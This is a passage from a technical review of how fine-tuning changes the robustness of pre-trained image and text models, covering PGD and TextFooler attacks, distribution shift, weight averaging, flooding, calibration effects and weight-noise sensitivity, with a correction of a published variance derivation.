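In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ViT-Base, a vision transformer pre-trained on the 14 million pictures of ImageNet-21k. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and uses attention layers to relate them to one another. The team fine-tuned the network in seven ways on five datasets, and on a sixth to study unfamiliar image styles, which gave 231 models. They attacked the models using PGD with 15 steps and a budget of 1/255, where each step moved a pixel value by a quarter of the budget. They tested each model every 50 fine-tuning steps up to step 700, every 1,000 up to step 3,000, and every 6,000 after that.

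On Caltech-256, which has about 30,600 photographs in 256 classes, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy peaked near 25% around step 400, then fell steadily to about 10% by convergence. These figures are for four of the methods, but Li and colleagues report the same rise, peak and decline for all seven, beginning within the first three epochs. Testing only once per epoch could have missed the peak.

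Robust accuracy rises at first because some weights, including those of the new final layer, start out random and the model still has to learn to classify. The later fall is more informative because at least 15% of test images withstood the attack at the peak but not at the end. If clean accuracy at step 400 was no higher than 90%, the share of correct answers that survived the attack fell from at least 28% to about 11%. PGD probably overestimates robust accuracy at both points, but its known failure late in training would make any decline look smaller.

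Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the model first adapting its pre-trained features and then learning fragile patterns from the new data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the decline also occurs with linear probing, which trains only the final layer and leaves the pre-trained features unchanged. The final layer must therefore be giving more weight to fragile features that were already there. The linear regression described earlier becomes fragile in the same way, by learning the weights of its weak features late.

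They also tried Places365, which has about 1.8 million photographs of scenes. Clean accuracy was only about 50% and robust accuracy about 5%, which they considered too low to show a trend. Still, robust accuracy was about 10% of clean accuracy, close to the final ratio on Caltech-256.

### Differences between datasets and methods

Robust accuracy declined least steeply on CIFAR-10, where it stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last two percentage points. On Caltech-256, CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), robust accuracy peaked and then dropped sharply as clean accuracy gained its last ten points.

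Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task. ImageNet-21k already covers all ten CIFAR-10 classes, while telling similar birds apart requires fine detail that an attacker can easily alter. Their explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in resolution and in the number of images per class. The model also had less to learn on CIFAR-10, so it is unsurprising that it lost less robustness there.

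The study compared the seven methods by plotting each checkpoint's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy. It kept only the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures, and calculated the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area is better.

| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
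| Linear probing | only the final layer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| BitFit | only the constants (biases) that each layer adds | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| LoRA | a compact correction to the attention weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | small extra modules inserted between layers | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Compacter | adapters compressed to fewer weights | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
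| (IA)³ | factors that scale values inside the network | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks, and that methods such as Compacter, which work on the attention layers, suit complex ones. The table supports this only weakly. BitFit leads clearly on the two CIFAR datasets, but Compacter beats it by only 0.01 on the other three. Adapter, which also works on the attention layers, does no better than full fine-tuning on any of those three.

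A high peak in robustness also raises the area more than lasting robustness does. Clean accuracy can't exceed 1, so the area can't exceed the highest robust accuracy any checkpoint reached. BitFit's area of 0.33 on Caltech-256 therefore means its robust accuracy peaked at 33% or more. But Li and colleagues found that BitFit lost robustness faster after its peak than LoRA or Adapter did. The area doesn't measure how much robustness is left at the end of training, which a developer who trains to convergence would need to know.

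Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, scores poorly on several of these datasets, but it isn't harmful in itself. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pre-trained networks on six datasets and found that full fine-tuning is the best choice overall when the training loss includes attacked images.

The final robustness on Caltech-256 is also far below what a pre-trained vision transformer can reach. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned one on the same dataset. It reached 78.7% clean accuracy and 41.7% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 4/255, four times the budget Li and colleagues used. Ngnawé and colleagues trained on clean images first, then gradually raised the budget. Using the full budget from the first step gave the same accuracy under attack but only 68.1% clean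 accuracy. On CUB-200, the gradual schedule raised clean accuracy from 42.8% to 73.4% and accuracy under attack from 15.1% to 23.6%.

### An error in the linear argument

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why robustness should depend on how many weights a method updates. They adapt the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and d weak ones, each with mean ηy for label y and variance 1. The pre-trained classifier gives every weak feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of those weights, so the score is

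$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{x_i}{d} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{x_i}{d}$$

To be right 99% of the time, the classifier needs a score whose mean is 2.33 standard deviations from zero. Li and colleagues put the variance of the score at (k + d)/d² and conclude that

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

With full fine-tuning, k equals d and the required η is lowest. The paper infers from this that full fine-tuning lets the model rely on weaker features, which makes it more vulnerable.

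The variance is wrong. The second sum repeats k features from the first, but the calculation treats them as new, independent features. Doubling a feature's weight multiplies its contribution to the variance by four, not by two. With k features at weight 2/d and the other d − k at weight 1/d, the variance is (d + 3k)/d², and the condition becomes

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33\,\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}$$

The table gives the required η for 10,000 weak features.

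| Weights updated (k) | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0233 | 0.0233 |
| 3,333 | 0.0202 | 0.0247 |
| 10,000 | 0.0165 | 0.0233 |

When k equals d, fine-tuning doubles every weight. This can't change a linear classifier's answers, so the requirement must be the same as before fine-tuning. At the published value of 0.0165, the classifier would be right only 95% of the time. For intermediate values of k, uneven weights average out the noise less well, so the requirement rises by up to 6%, the opposite of what the published formula predicts.

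The conclusion doesn't follow even when the algebra is corrected. η is a property of the data, so fine-tuning can't change it. A lower requirement on η would let a classifier succeed on data with weaker features, but it wouldn't weaken the features of a given dataset. k doesn't affect how large an attack has to be either, because an attacker with an L-infinity budget above η can reverse the average score whichever weights fine-tuning has doubled. The classifier gives the strong feature a weight of zero both before and after fine-tuning, so it can't represent a shift from robust features to fragile ones.

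Only the original point of Tsipras and colleagues about combining many weak features remains, and it concerns the number of features in the task, d, not the method of fine-tuning. The measured rise and fall of robust accuracy doesn't depend on the argument.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image

Images can also differ from a fine-tuned model's training data without any attack, which is called distribution shift. Li and colleagues tested its effect with DomainNet, a collection of about 587,000 pictures in six styles, including photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. They fine-tuned a model on one style and tested it on others throughout training. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose together with clean accuracy and levelled off below it. Both dipped slightly after convergence, probably because of ordinary overfitting, but neither collapsed as accuracy under attack did.

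An earlier study seems to contradict this, because it found that fine-tuning wears away a kind of robustness to distribution shift. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

$$\rho = \text{accuracy under shift} - \beta(\text{clean accuracy})$$

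The function β comes from a line fitted to many ordinary models, much like the one that Miller and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog. For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected copy of the CIFAR-10 test set, the fit is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta) = 0.8318\;\mathrm{logit}(\text{clean accuracy}) - 0.4736$$

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). A model with 90% clean accuracy should therefore score 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and one with 97% should score 91.8%. Suppose that a checkpoint halfway through fine-tuning scores 90% and 83%, and the last one scores 97% and 92%. Effective robustness falls from 3.5 points to 0.2, even though accuracy on the new images rises by nine points.

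Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them after every epoch. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through, and had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 by the end of fine-tuning, while accuracy on both the original and the shifted test images kept rising. Some effective robustness remained at convergence on two other shifted test sets, one of them made up of artistic renditions. Networks that started from random weights never had a significant amount. The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger and more varied pre-training datasets.

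Effective robustness can therefore disappear even while accuracy under shift closely follows clean accuracy, as it did in the DomainNet tests. The pre-trained models that Andreassen and colleagues studied lost their advantage over ordinary models with the same clean accuracy, but they didn't get worse at classifying shifted images. Accuracy under adversarial attack did fall.

A network that loses its effective robustness also loses an ability that ordinary models lack. At its peak, the best network correctly classified about 10% of the ImageNet images that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong. Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve effective robustness by mixing pre-training images into fine-tuning. A ResNet-18 trained this way forgot less of its original ImageNet task, keeping 63% accuracy instead of 39%, but kept no more of its effective robustness.

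### Feature distortion and weight averaging

Fine-tuning every weight can also make a model less accurate on shifted images than linear probing would. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten kinds of shift. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on familiar images and 59.3% on shifted ones, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%.

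They explain the difference with a two-layer linear model that predicts $v^{\top}Bx$, where B extracts features from the input x and v is the final layer. Gradient descent changes B only in directions that occur in the training inputs. The final layer then adapts to the changed features and no longer fits those of inputs that point in other directions.

For example, suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and pre-training has produced the single feature $0.71x_1 + 0.71x_2$, which needs only a final weight of 1.41 to give that output. In every fine-tuning example, however, $x_2$ is zero.

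- Linear probing keeps the feature and learns the final weight of 1.41. The model is then correct everywhere, including on inputs that contain $x_2$.
- Full fine-tuning starts with a final weight of zero and changes both layers together. The part of the feature that depends on $x_1$ grows to 1.13, and the final weight stops at 0.88, since 1.13 × 0.88 is 1. The part that depends on $x_2$ stays at 0.71, so the model predicts $x_1 + 0.62x_2$.

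Both models fit the training data perfectly, but the fully fine-tuned one is wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't zero. Early stopping doesn't help, because the fine-tuned model's coefficient on $x_2$ only rises from 0 to 0.62 during training, and the correct value is 1. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. In their experiments, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy on shifted images, compared with 67.1% for linear probing, even when they used those images to choose the stopping point.

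This explanation suggests training the final layer first and then the whole network. In the example, the model would already be correct when full fine-tuning began, so fine-tuning would not change it. In the experiments, this two-step training raised average accuracy to 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on shifted ones. The direct evidence of distortion is less striking. On one animal dataset, features moved only about 13% further for familiar images than for shifted ones, although training the final layer first made them move far less for both.

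In the DomainNet tests by Li and colleagues, the ranking was reversed. Full fine-tuning did best on unfamiliar styles, averaging 73%, and linear probing did worst, averaging 61%. Kumar and colleagues had found 55.5% for full fine-tuning and 79.7% for linear probing on a smaller version of the same collection. The quality of the pre-trained features may explain the difference, because linear probing can do well only if those features already work for the unfamiliar images. ImageNet-21k consists mainly of photographs, so a network pre-trained on it may need to change its features before it can handle drawings.

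Developers can also undo part of the change after fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged each weight before fine-tuning, $θ_0$, with the same weight afterwards, $θ_1$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Measuring how fine-tuning changes robustness requires a starting model that can already do the task. Studies have mostly used CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without fine-tuning by choosing the best match among captions such as "a photo of a dog". The table gives the accuracy of a large CLIP model, in per cent.

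| Weights | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the two (α = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beat the other two models on both measures. Accuracy stayed high along the whole straight line between $θ_0$ and $θ_1$, although averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a useless network.

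Wortsman and colleagues also found that accuracy on the target dataset is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning reduces robustness. Two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points.

### Current vision-language models

Newer vision-language models can lose much more robustness than the CLIP model in that table. The evidence covers distribution shift, not attacks, so it doesn't show whether their adversarial robustness rises and falls as ViT-Base's did.

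Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, built a benchmark from eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a model on one variant, measured the change in its average accuracy on the other seven, and repeated this for all eight. The comparison now includes SigLIP 2, a vision-language model from 2025. The table gives the average change in percentage points. LAION is a collection of captioned web pictures, and the number after its name gives the number of pictures. The last column shows results for elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights it estimates to be most important.

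| Pre-trained model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Averaged weights | Elastic weight consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION, 100 million | −7.3 | +1.7 | −1.5 |
| CLIP, LAION, 2 billion | −37.4 | −23.2 | −13.1 |
| SigLIP | −21.3 | −4.3 | −1.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | −25.7 | −7.3 | −3.1 |

Averaging the weights recovered most of the loss for SigLIP and SigLIP 2, but well under half of it for the CLIP model pre-trained on two billion images. Elastic weight consolidation did better on the last three models. However, a method that keeps a model close to its starting point will naturally preserve more of its old abilities, so a developer would also need to check how well the model learned the new task.

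Here accuracy itself fell, as well as the advantage over ordinary models. The average accuracy of the CLIP model pre-trained on two billion pictures fell from 53.5% to 16.1% on the shifted test sets. A version pre-trained on 400 million started lower, at 50.2%, but ended higher, at 19.0%. Related models that had already been fine-tuned once on ImageNet lost much of their accuracy early on. They had no initial rise like the one on Caltech-256, because they could already classify the images when fine-tuning began.

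Hwang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models pre-trained on the largest datasets are the most easily damaged by fine-tuning, but the size of the damage depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings. One of these models lost 38.1 points with the benchmark's standard settings but only 4.8 with a different optimiser, AdamW, and a learning rate of 0.00001. The models with the largest pre-training datasets still came last under the gentler settings, so the ranking is better supported than the sizes of the losses.

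The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on a few ImageNet pictures per class, it got worse at classifying even other ordinary ImageNet pictures. They also fine-tuned a related model on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures until it classified 99.9% of them correctly. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2, which closely imitates those pictures, dropped from 75.6% to 59.4%. Some of the robustness loss measured on the benchmark is therefore a general loss of ability rather than a specific weakness on unfamiliar styles.

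The internal cause is still unknown. Hwang and colleagues froze one layer in the middle of the network, which seemed a likely cause because fine-tuning had changed it far more than the layer just before it. The average loss grew from 38.1 points to 50.1 instead of shrinking.

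## Text models under word changes and weight noise

Developers now build most text classifiers, like image classifiers, by fine-tuning a pre-trained network on a smaller labelled dataset. The studies that tracked text classifiers from epoch to epoch don't report the rise and fall in robustness that ViT-Base showed on Caltech-256. Language models pre-trained on very large amounts of text provide better evidence that fragility appears late in training, but this is fragility to small changes in the model's weights, which is a poor guide to fragility to changes in its input.

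### How TextFooler attacks a sentence

Text has no equivalent of one brightness step. An attacker has to replace whole words or characters, and has to search for replacements that change the model's answer but keep the meaning. The usual test is TextFooler, a synonym attack that needs only the model's output scores. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, describe how attacks of this kind work:

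1. The attack deletes each word in turn and measures how far the score for the correct class falls.
2. It takes the word with the largest fall and looks up synonyms, for example words with similar vectors in a word-embedding model.
3. It tries the synonyms and keeps the one that lowers the score most.
4. It moves on to the next most important word, and stops when the model's answer changes or it runs out of candidates.

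Suppose a classifier gives "a charming and beautifully made film" a 0.97 probability of being positive. The probability drops to 0.80 without "beautifully", to 0.88 without "charming" and to 0.96 without "film", so the attack starts with "beautifully". Replacing it with "prettily" might lower the probability to 0.75, and then replacing "charming" with "quaint" might lower it to 0.45, which changes the classifier's answer to negative. Among other attacks, BERT-Attack gets replacement words from a language model, DeepWordBug misspells words, and TextBugger combines misspellings with word swaps.

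Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the search. As with images, it is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the bound is probably looser for text. If eight words in a sentence have ten synonyms each, the sentence has 11⁸ (about 214 million) possible versions. In the experiments below, TextFooler tried an average of about 90 to 1,500 versions per text against ordinary classifiers.

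A budget counted in words isn't comparable to one counted in pixel values. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every number in an image slightly, while a word budget lets the attacker change a few words completely. Some attacks instead limit how much the sentence's meaning may change, measured by the angle between two sentence vectors, but a swap can stay within that limit even if a human reader would reject it. A longer review also gives the attacker more words to try. We therefore can't rank the robustness of a text classifier with 11% accuracy under TextFooler against that of an image classifier with 28% accuracy at 1/255.

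### How confidence misleads the search

TextFooler doesn't use gradients, but it can still fail against a very confident model. Suppose a two-class model has a margin of 4, and deleting a certain word lowers the margin to 3. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.982 to 0.953, so TextFooler can identify the word as important. If all the scores were ten times larger, the margins would be 40 and 30, and both probabilities would round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so deleting the word would appear to have no effect.

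In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this on DeBERTa, a pre-trained text model, after fine-tuning it on film reviews. They scaled up the model's scores without changing any of its answers, then attacked it. They also attacked it after calibration, which divides the scores by the constant that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent. Accuracy without an attack was 88.96% throughout.

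| Attack | Original scores | Scaled up | Scaled up, then calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.82 | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| PWWS (synonyms) | 20.42 | 59.29 | 20.45 |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 20.11 | 65.60 | 21.64 |

The same thing can happen by accident. When Raina and colleagues normalised the gradients during otherwise ordinary training, average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.96%, and accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 47.22%. After calibration, accuracy under the attack fell back to 18.79%. Extremely low confidence can also disrupt an attack. With confidence barely above 50%, accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.18%, again with no change in the model's answers.

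Hoang and colleagues use a related weakness as a defence by adding random noise inside the network at test time. The noise makes the measured importance of each word unreliable, so the attack targets the wrong words. Sentences that would fool the model may still exist, but the attack is less likely to find them.

Confidence usually grows during accuracy-only training, so a late checkpoint may look more robust than it is. This error is probably small for the ordinary model, whose confidence is 97%. But when a method changes confidence, a study reporting a large gain from it needs to repeat the attack after calibration.

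### Keeping the training loss above a floor

If fitting the last training examples makes a text classifier fragile, keeping the training loss away from zero should make it more robust. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, tried this with an existing method called flooding, which replaces the loss J with

$$\tilde{J} = |J - b| + b$$

The constant b is the flood level. While the loss is above b, training proceeds as usual. When the loss falls below b, the sign of the gradient reverses and the next step pushes the loss back up. With b = 0.2, for example, a batch with a loss of 0.15 is treated as having a loss of 0.25, which training can reduce only by fitting the batch less closely. The method uses no attacked examples and takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

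Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why this should help. Suppose one step goes down the gradient g and the next goes up it, both with learning rate η. The two steps almost cancel, and what remains is approximately

$$\theta_{n+1} \approx \theta_{n-1} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta \lVert g(\theta_{n-1})\rVert^2$$

The weights therefore drift toward places where the loss is flatter. However, at 0.00002, a typical learning rate for this kind of model, the factor η²/2 is a hundred thousand times smaller than the learning rate, so the drift would matter only if the loss were very strongly curved. The argument is also about flatness on clean data, which Stutz and colleagues warn can't be expected to track robustness.

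The best flood level differs between datasets, and small changes to it can greatly change the result. Flooding-X narrows the search by comparing the gradients of different training batches. While the gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on one batch tends to lower it on the others. Once they begin to point in opposing directions, the model is starting to overfit, and Flooding-X uses the training loss at that point as the flood level.

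Liu and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a pre-trained text model with 110 million parameters. They used film reviews (IMDB), short phrases from film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News), questions paired with possible answers (QNLI), and sentence pairs that may be paraphrases (MRPC). Each model trained for ten epochs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with TextFooler as the attack.

| Dataset | Training examples | Clean, ordinary | Clean, Flooding-X | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, Flooding-X |
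|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 95.0 | 97.5 | 24.5 | 40.5 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 20.5 | 42.4 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 10.8 | 34.9 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 90.6 | 91.8 | 5.3 | 27.9 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 83.8 | 88.9 | 6.4 | 19.9 |

On four of the five datasets, Flooding-X also did better under TextFooler than the adversarial training methods in the comparison. On QNLI it came within 0.2 points of the best of them.

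Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy under attack after each epoch on SST-2. By epoch 5, Flooding-X had reached about the final level of ordinary fine-tuning, and it improved steeply from epoch 7 onward. They mention no peak and decline in the ordinary run. If there was none, the loss floor added robustness that ordinary fine-tuning never had, rather than preventing a decline.

Zhu and Rao (2023) couldn't reproduce the gains from flooding. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, they fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and measured 7.00% accuracy under TextFooler without flooding. With flood levels of 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05, accuracy was 4.93%, 7.49% and 4.13%. They concluded that flooding doesn't improve robustness by itself. Because the method is so sensitive to the flood level, they may have missed a level that works, but a 24-point gain that another team couldn't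 reproduce is weak support for any explanation of why text classifiers are fragile.

Zhu and Rao did find flooding useful against robust overfitting. When they trained BERT adversarially, its loss on attacked training examples quickly approached zero, while its loss on attacked test examples rose from the first epochs onward. A flood level of 0.1 kept the test loss low and stopped it from rising. This result concerns a model that memorises the attacks in its training data, and accuracy-only training includes no attacks.

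### Training examples that help or hurt robustness

Zheng, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness*, studied ordinary fine-tuning in more detail. At every epoch they ran PGD against each training example, altering the word vectors inside BERT, as in the delayed-robustness test on a small text transformer. They averaged each example's attacked loss over the epochs. For the most robust tenth of SST-2, the attacked loss fell steadily during fine-tuning, although the model never trained on an attacked example.

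Robust examples tend to be simple and direct, such as "bright shining star", while fragile ones are often ambiguous, such as "hard-driving narcissism is a given". Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned new models on half of the data at a time and tested them with TextFooler. QQP is a dataset of question pairs, some of which are paraphrases.

| Training data | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | QQP, clean | QQP, attacked |
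|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 92.1 | 6.1 | 90.1 | 20.8 |
| Most robust half | 91.1 | 23.9 | 75.5 | 28.7 |
| Half with the most variable loss | 91.6 | 17.2 | 88.9 | 20.6 |
| Least robust half | 93.1 | 4.7 | 86.2 | 18.3 |

On SST-2, training on the least robust half of the examples gave the highest clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy under attack, as we'd expect if those examples teach useful but non-robust features. Ease of learning explains only part of the difference, because a half chosen for low and steady loss on clean examples gave 12.7% accuracy under attack instead of 23.9%.

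Zheng and colleagues also tracked training on the most robust half of the data for five epochs. The loss approached zero on clean training examples and rose on clean test examples, a common sign of overfitting, yet accuracy under attack kept improving. This is direct evidence against a general rule that text classifiers become fragile as they fit their last examples. However, the data was selected for robustness, and five epochs is a short run.

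In another experiment, they alternated training between the two halves, two epochs at a time. Each period on the robust half raised accuracy under attack, but the gains shrank as the model's loss on those examples approached zero. They concluded that the model fits robust examples through simple patterns before it has learned all of their robust features.

To slow this down, they applied flooding only to the robust half and trained normally on the rest. Accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 rose from 6.1% to 46.0%. It was only 11.9% when they applied flooding to the least robust half instead. This supports flooding, but it isn't an independent replication because the two flooding papers share several authors.

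They also tried label smoothing, which trains the model toward less certain answers. On AG News, accuracy under attack rose from 14.7% to 79.4%. A gain this large may come partly from misleading the attack's search. With their smoothing setting of 0.8 and four classes, the target probability is only 0.4 for the correct class and 0.2 for each of the others. A model trained this way has a narrow range of confidence, and Raina and colleagues showed that this alone can make text attacks fail. Attacking the model again after calibration would show how much of the gain was real.

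### What robust subnetworks found early can tell us

A text classifier's robustness depends partly on which parts of the pre-trained network it uses. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained BERT adversarially for a short time, removed the attention heads and neurons that contributed least, and reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values. They then fine-tuned this smaller network for ten epochs for accuracy alone. On IMDB, it kept 63.8% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, compared with 11.8% for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network.

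The choice of parts settled within 0.15 to 0.3 epochs of adversarial training, so it doesn't support the idea that robustness comes first in accuracy-only training. When Xi and colleagues removed the adversarial loss from the search, the resulting subnetwork scored 6.4% on IMDB, about the same as one with randomly removed parts. An early choice of structure therefore doesn't produce robustness by itself. But the experiment shows that ten epochs of accuracy-only fine-tuning needn't leave a network fragile if it starts with a suitable structure.

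Differences between laboratories also make small changes hard to interpret. The four teams that fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 reported clean accuracies between 92.0% and 92.7%, but their ordinary models scored 6.1%, 7.0%, 10.8% and 17.9% under TextFooler. Comparing a short run in one paper with a long run in another would therefore mean very little.

BERT and DeBERTa are also small and old by current standards. Raina and colleagues say that larger generative language models still need to be investigated, and these models may not change in the same way during fine-tuning.

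### Why longer fine-tuning can help on challenge sets

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that longer fine-tuning improved accuracy on challenge sets, which contain examples that defeat a common shortcut. In paraphrase detection, for instance, two sentences with the same words usually mean the same thing, but "trains from Paris to Rome" and "trains from Rome to Paris" do not. Accuracy on ordinary test examples levelled off early, while accuracy on these exceptions kept rising.

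The delay makes sense if such exceptions are rare in the training data. Once the model has fitted the common pattern, the exceptions account for most of the remaining loss, so further training mostly teaches the model to handle them, for example by using word order.

In this late phase, a model may also memorise mislabelled or ambiguous examples. Learning the rare examples helps the model on new sentences of the same kind if they share a real pattern, as sentences with reversed word order do, but fitting isolated mistakes can only create small regions of wrong answers.

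A model can therefore improve on challenge sets and become easier to fool with synonyms during the same epochs. A challenge set is a fixed list of sentences written without reference to the model, whereas TextFooler searches for a particular model's weaknesses. For example, a model could learn to use word order, which would help on a challenge set, and also learn to treat "prettily" as slightly negative, which TextFooler could exploit. Similarly, an image model's accuracy in fog can rise while its accuracy under attack falls.

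### Weight noise is different from input noise

Researchers who study large language models more often test sensitivity to changes in the weights, which is a different property from robustness to changes in the text. This sensitivity causes problems in practice because fine-tuning a model changes its weights, and so does rounding them to save memory.

In a linear model with score w·x, changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ, while changing the weights by ν changes it by ν·x. Input changes therefore do more damage when the weights are large, and weight changes do more damage when the inputs are large. Two tiny models show how far apart the two properties can be:

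- A model gives every input the score a − b, with a = 1,000 and b = 999. No change to the input can affect its answer, but raising b by 0.2% reverses the answer.
- A model gives the score 100x, and a typical input is x = 0.1. Lowering the input by 0.11 reverses the answer. Lowering the weight by 0.11 only reduces the score from 10 to 9.989.

A network that withstood every weight change up to a certain size would also withstand the matching input changes, though the reverse does not follow. This is because any change to an input has the same effect on that input as some change to the first layer's weights, as the discussion of flat minima showed. Testing with random weight noise can't establish that a network withstands every such change, because it tests typical changes and an attacker looks for the worst one. In the linear regression with 100 weak features, an attack added about 100 times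 as much error as random noise of the same size.

Word changes and weight noise also differ in size in text models. Suppose each word has a vector of 768 numbers with a standard deviation of 0.04, and two synonyms have unrelated vectors. Swapping one for the other moves the vector by about 1.6, while weight noise with a tenth of that standard deviation moves it by only 0.11. Even if the synonyms were half as far apart, the swap would move the vector about seven times as far as the noise. Testing a model with weight noise can suggest that it depends on finely balanced features, which an attacker might also exploit, but someone would still have to attack the model to find out whether they can be exploited.

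### Gaussian noise in overtrained language models

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that language models became more sensitive to weight changes when they trained on more text. They pre-trained small models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model had its own complete run, in which the learning rate followed a smooth cosine curve down to zero. They then added Gaussian noise to the finished weights:

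$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \gamma^2 \Sigma)$$

Σ describes how widely the weights varied at the start of training, and γ sets the size of the noise. A given γ therefore added the same amount of noise to every model of the same size, however long the model had trained.

They measured damage by the increase in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. At any fixed noise level γ, the increase was larger for models trained on more tokens. The scale of perplexity can't explain this, because models trained on more tokens start from a lower perplexity, so the same rise in loss would produce a smaller increase. Changes in the size of the weights might explain part of it, because the noise was scaled to the starting weights, not the final ones.

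Without noise, models trained on more tokens were always better. With noise, perplexity fell and then rose as the number of training tokens grew, and it began rising earlier when the noise was larger. This resembles the linear regression, where error under attack fell while the model learned strong features and then rose while it learned weak ones.

Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. If a feature has strength σ, learning it removes σ² from the loss. But noise in one layer passes through the weights of the other, which adds 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network. The net change in the noisy model's loss is

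$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a feature lowers the noisy model's loss only if the feature's strength is above 0.5. A feature of strength 2 removes 4 from the loss, and the noise adds back 1. A feature of strength 0.2 removes only 0.04 and the noise adds 0.1, so the loss would be lower without it. The noise adds more than this small feature removes because each layer needs a weight of about 0.45, the square root of 0.2, to produce it.

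Fine-tuning had much the same effect as noise. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the small models at a fixed learning rate, models with longer pre-training lost more of their original ability. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped in some cases, but not all. They also fine-tuned public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens then scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. These checkpoints came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of data.

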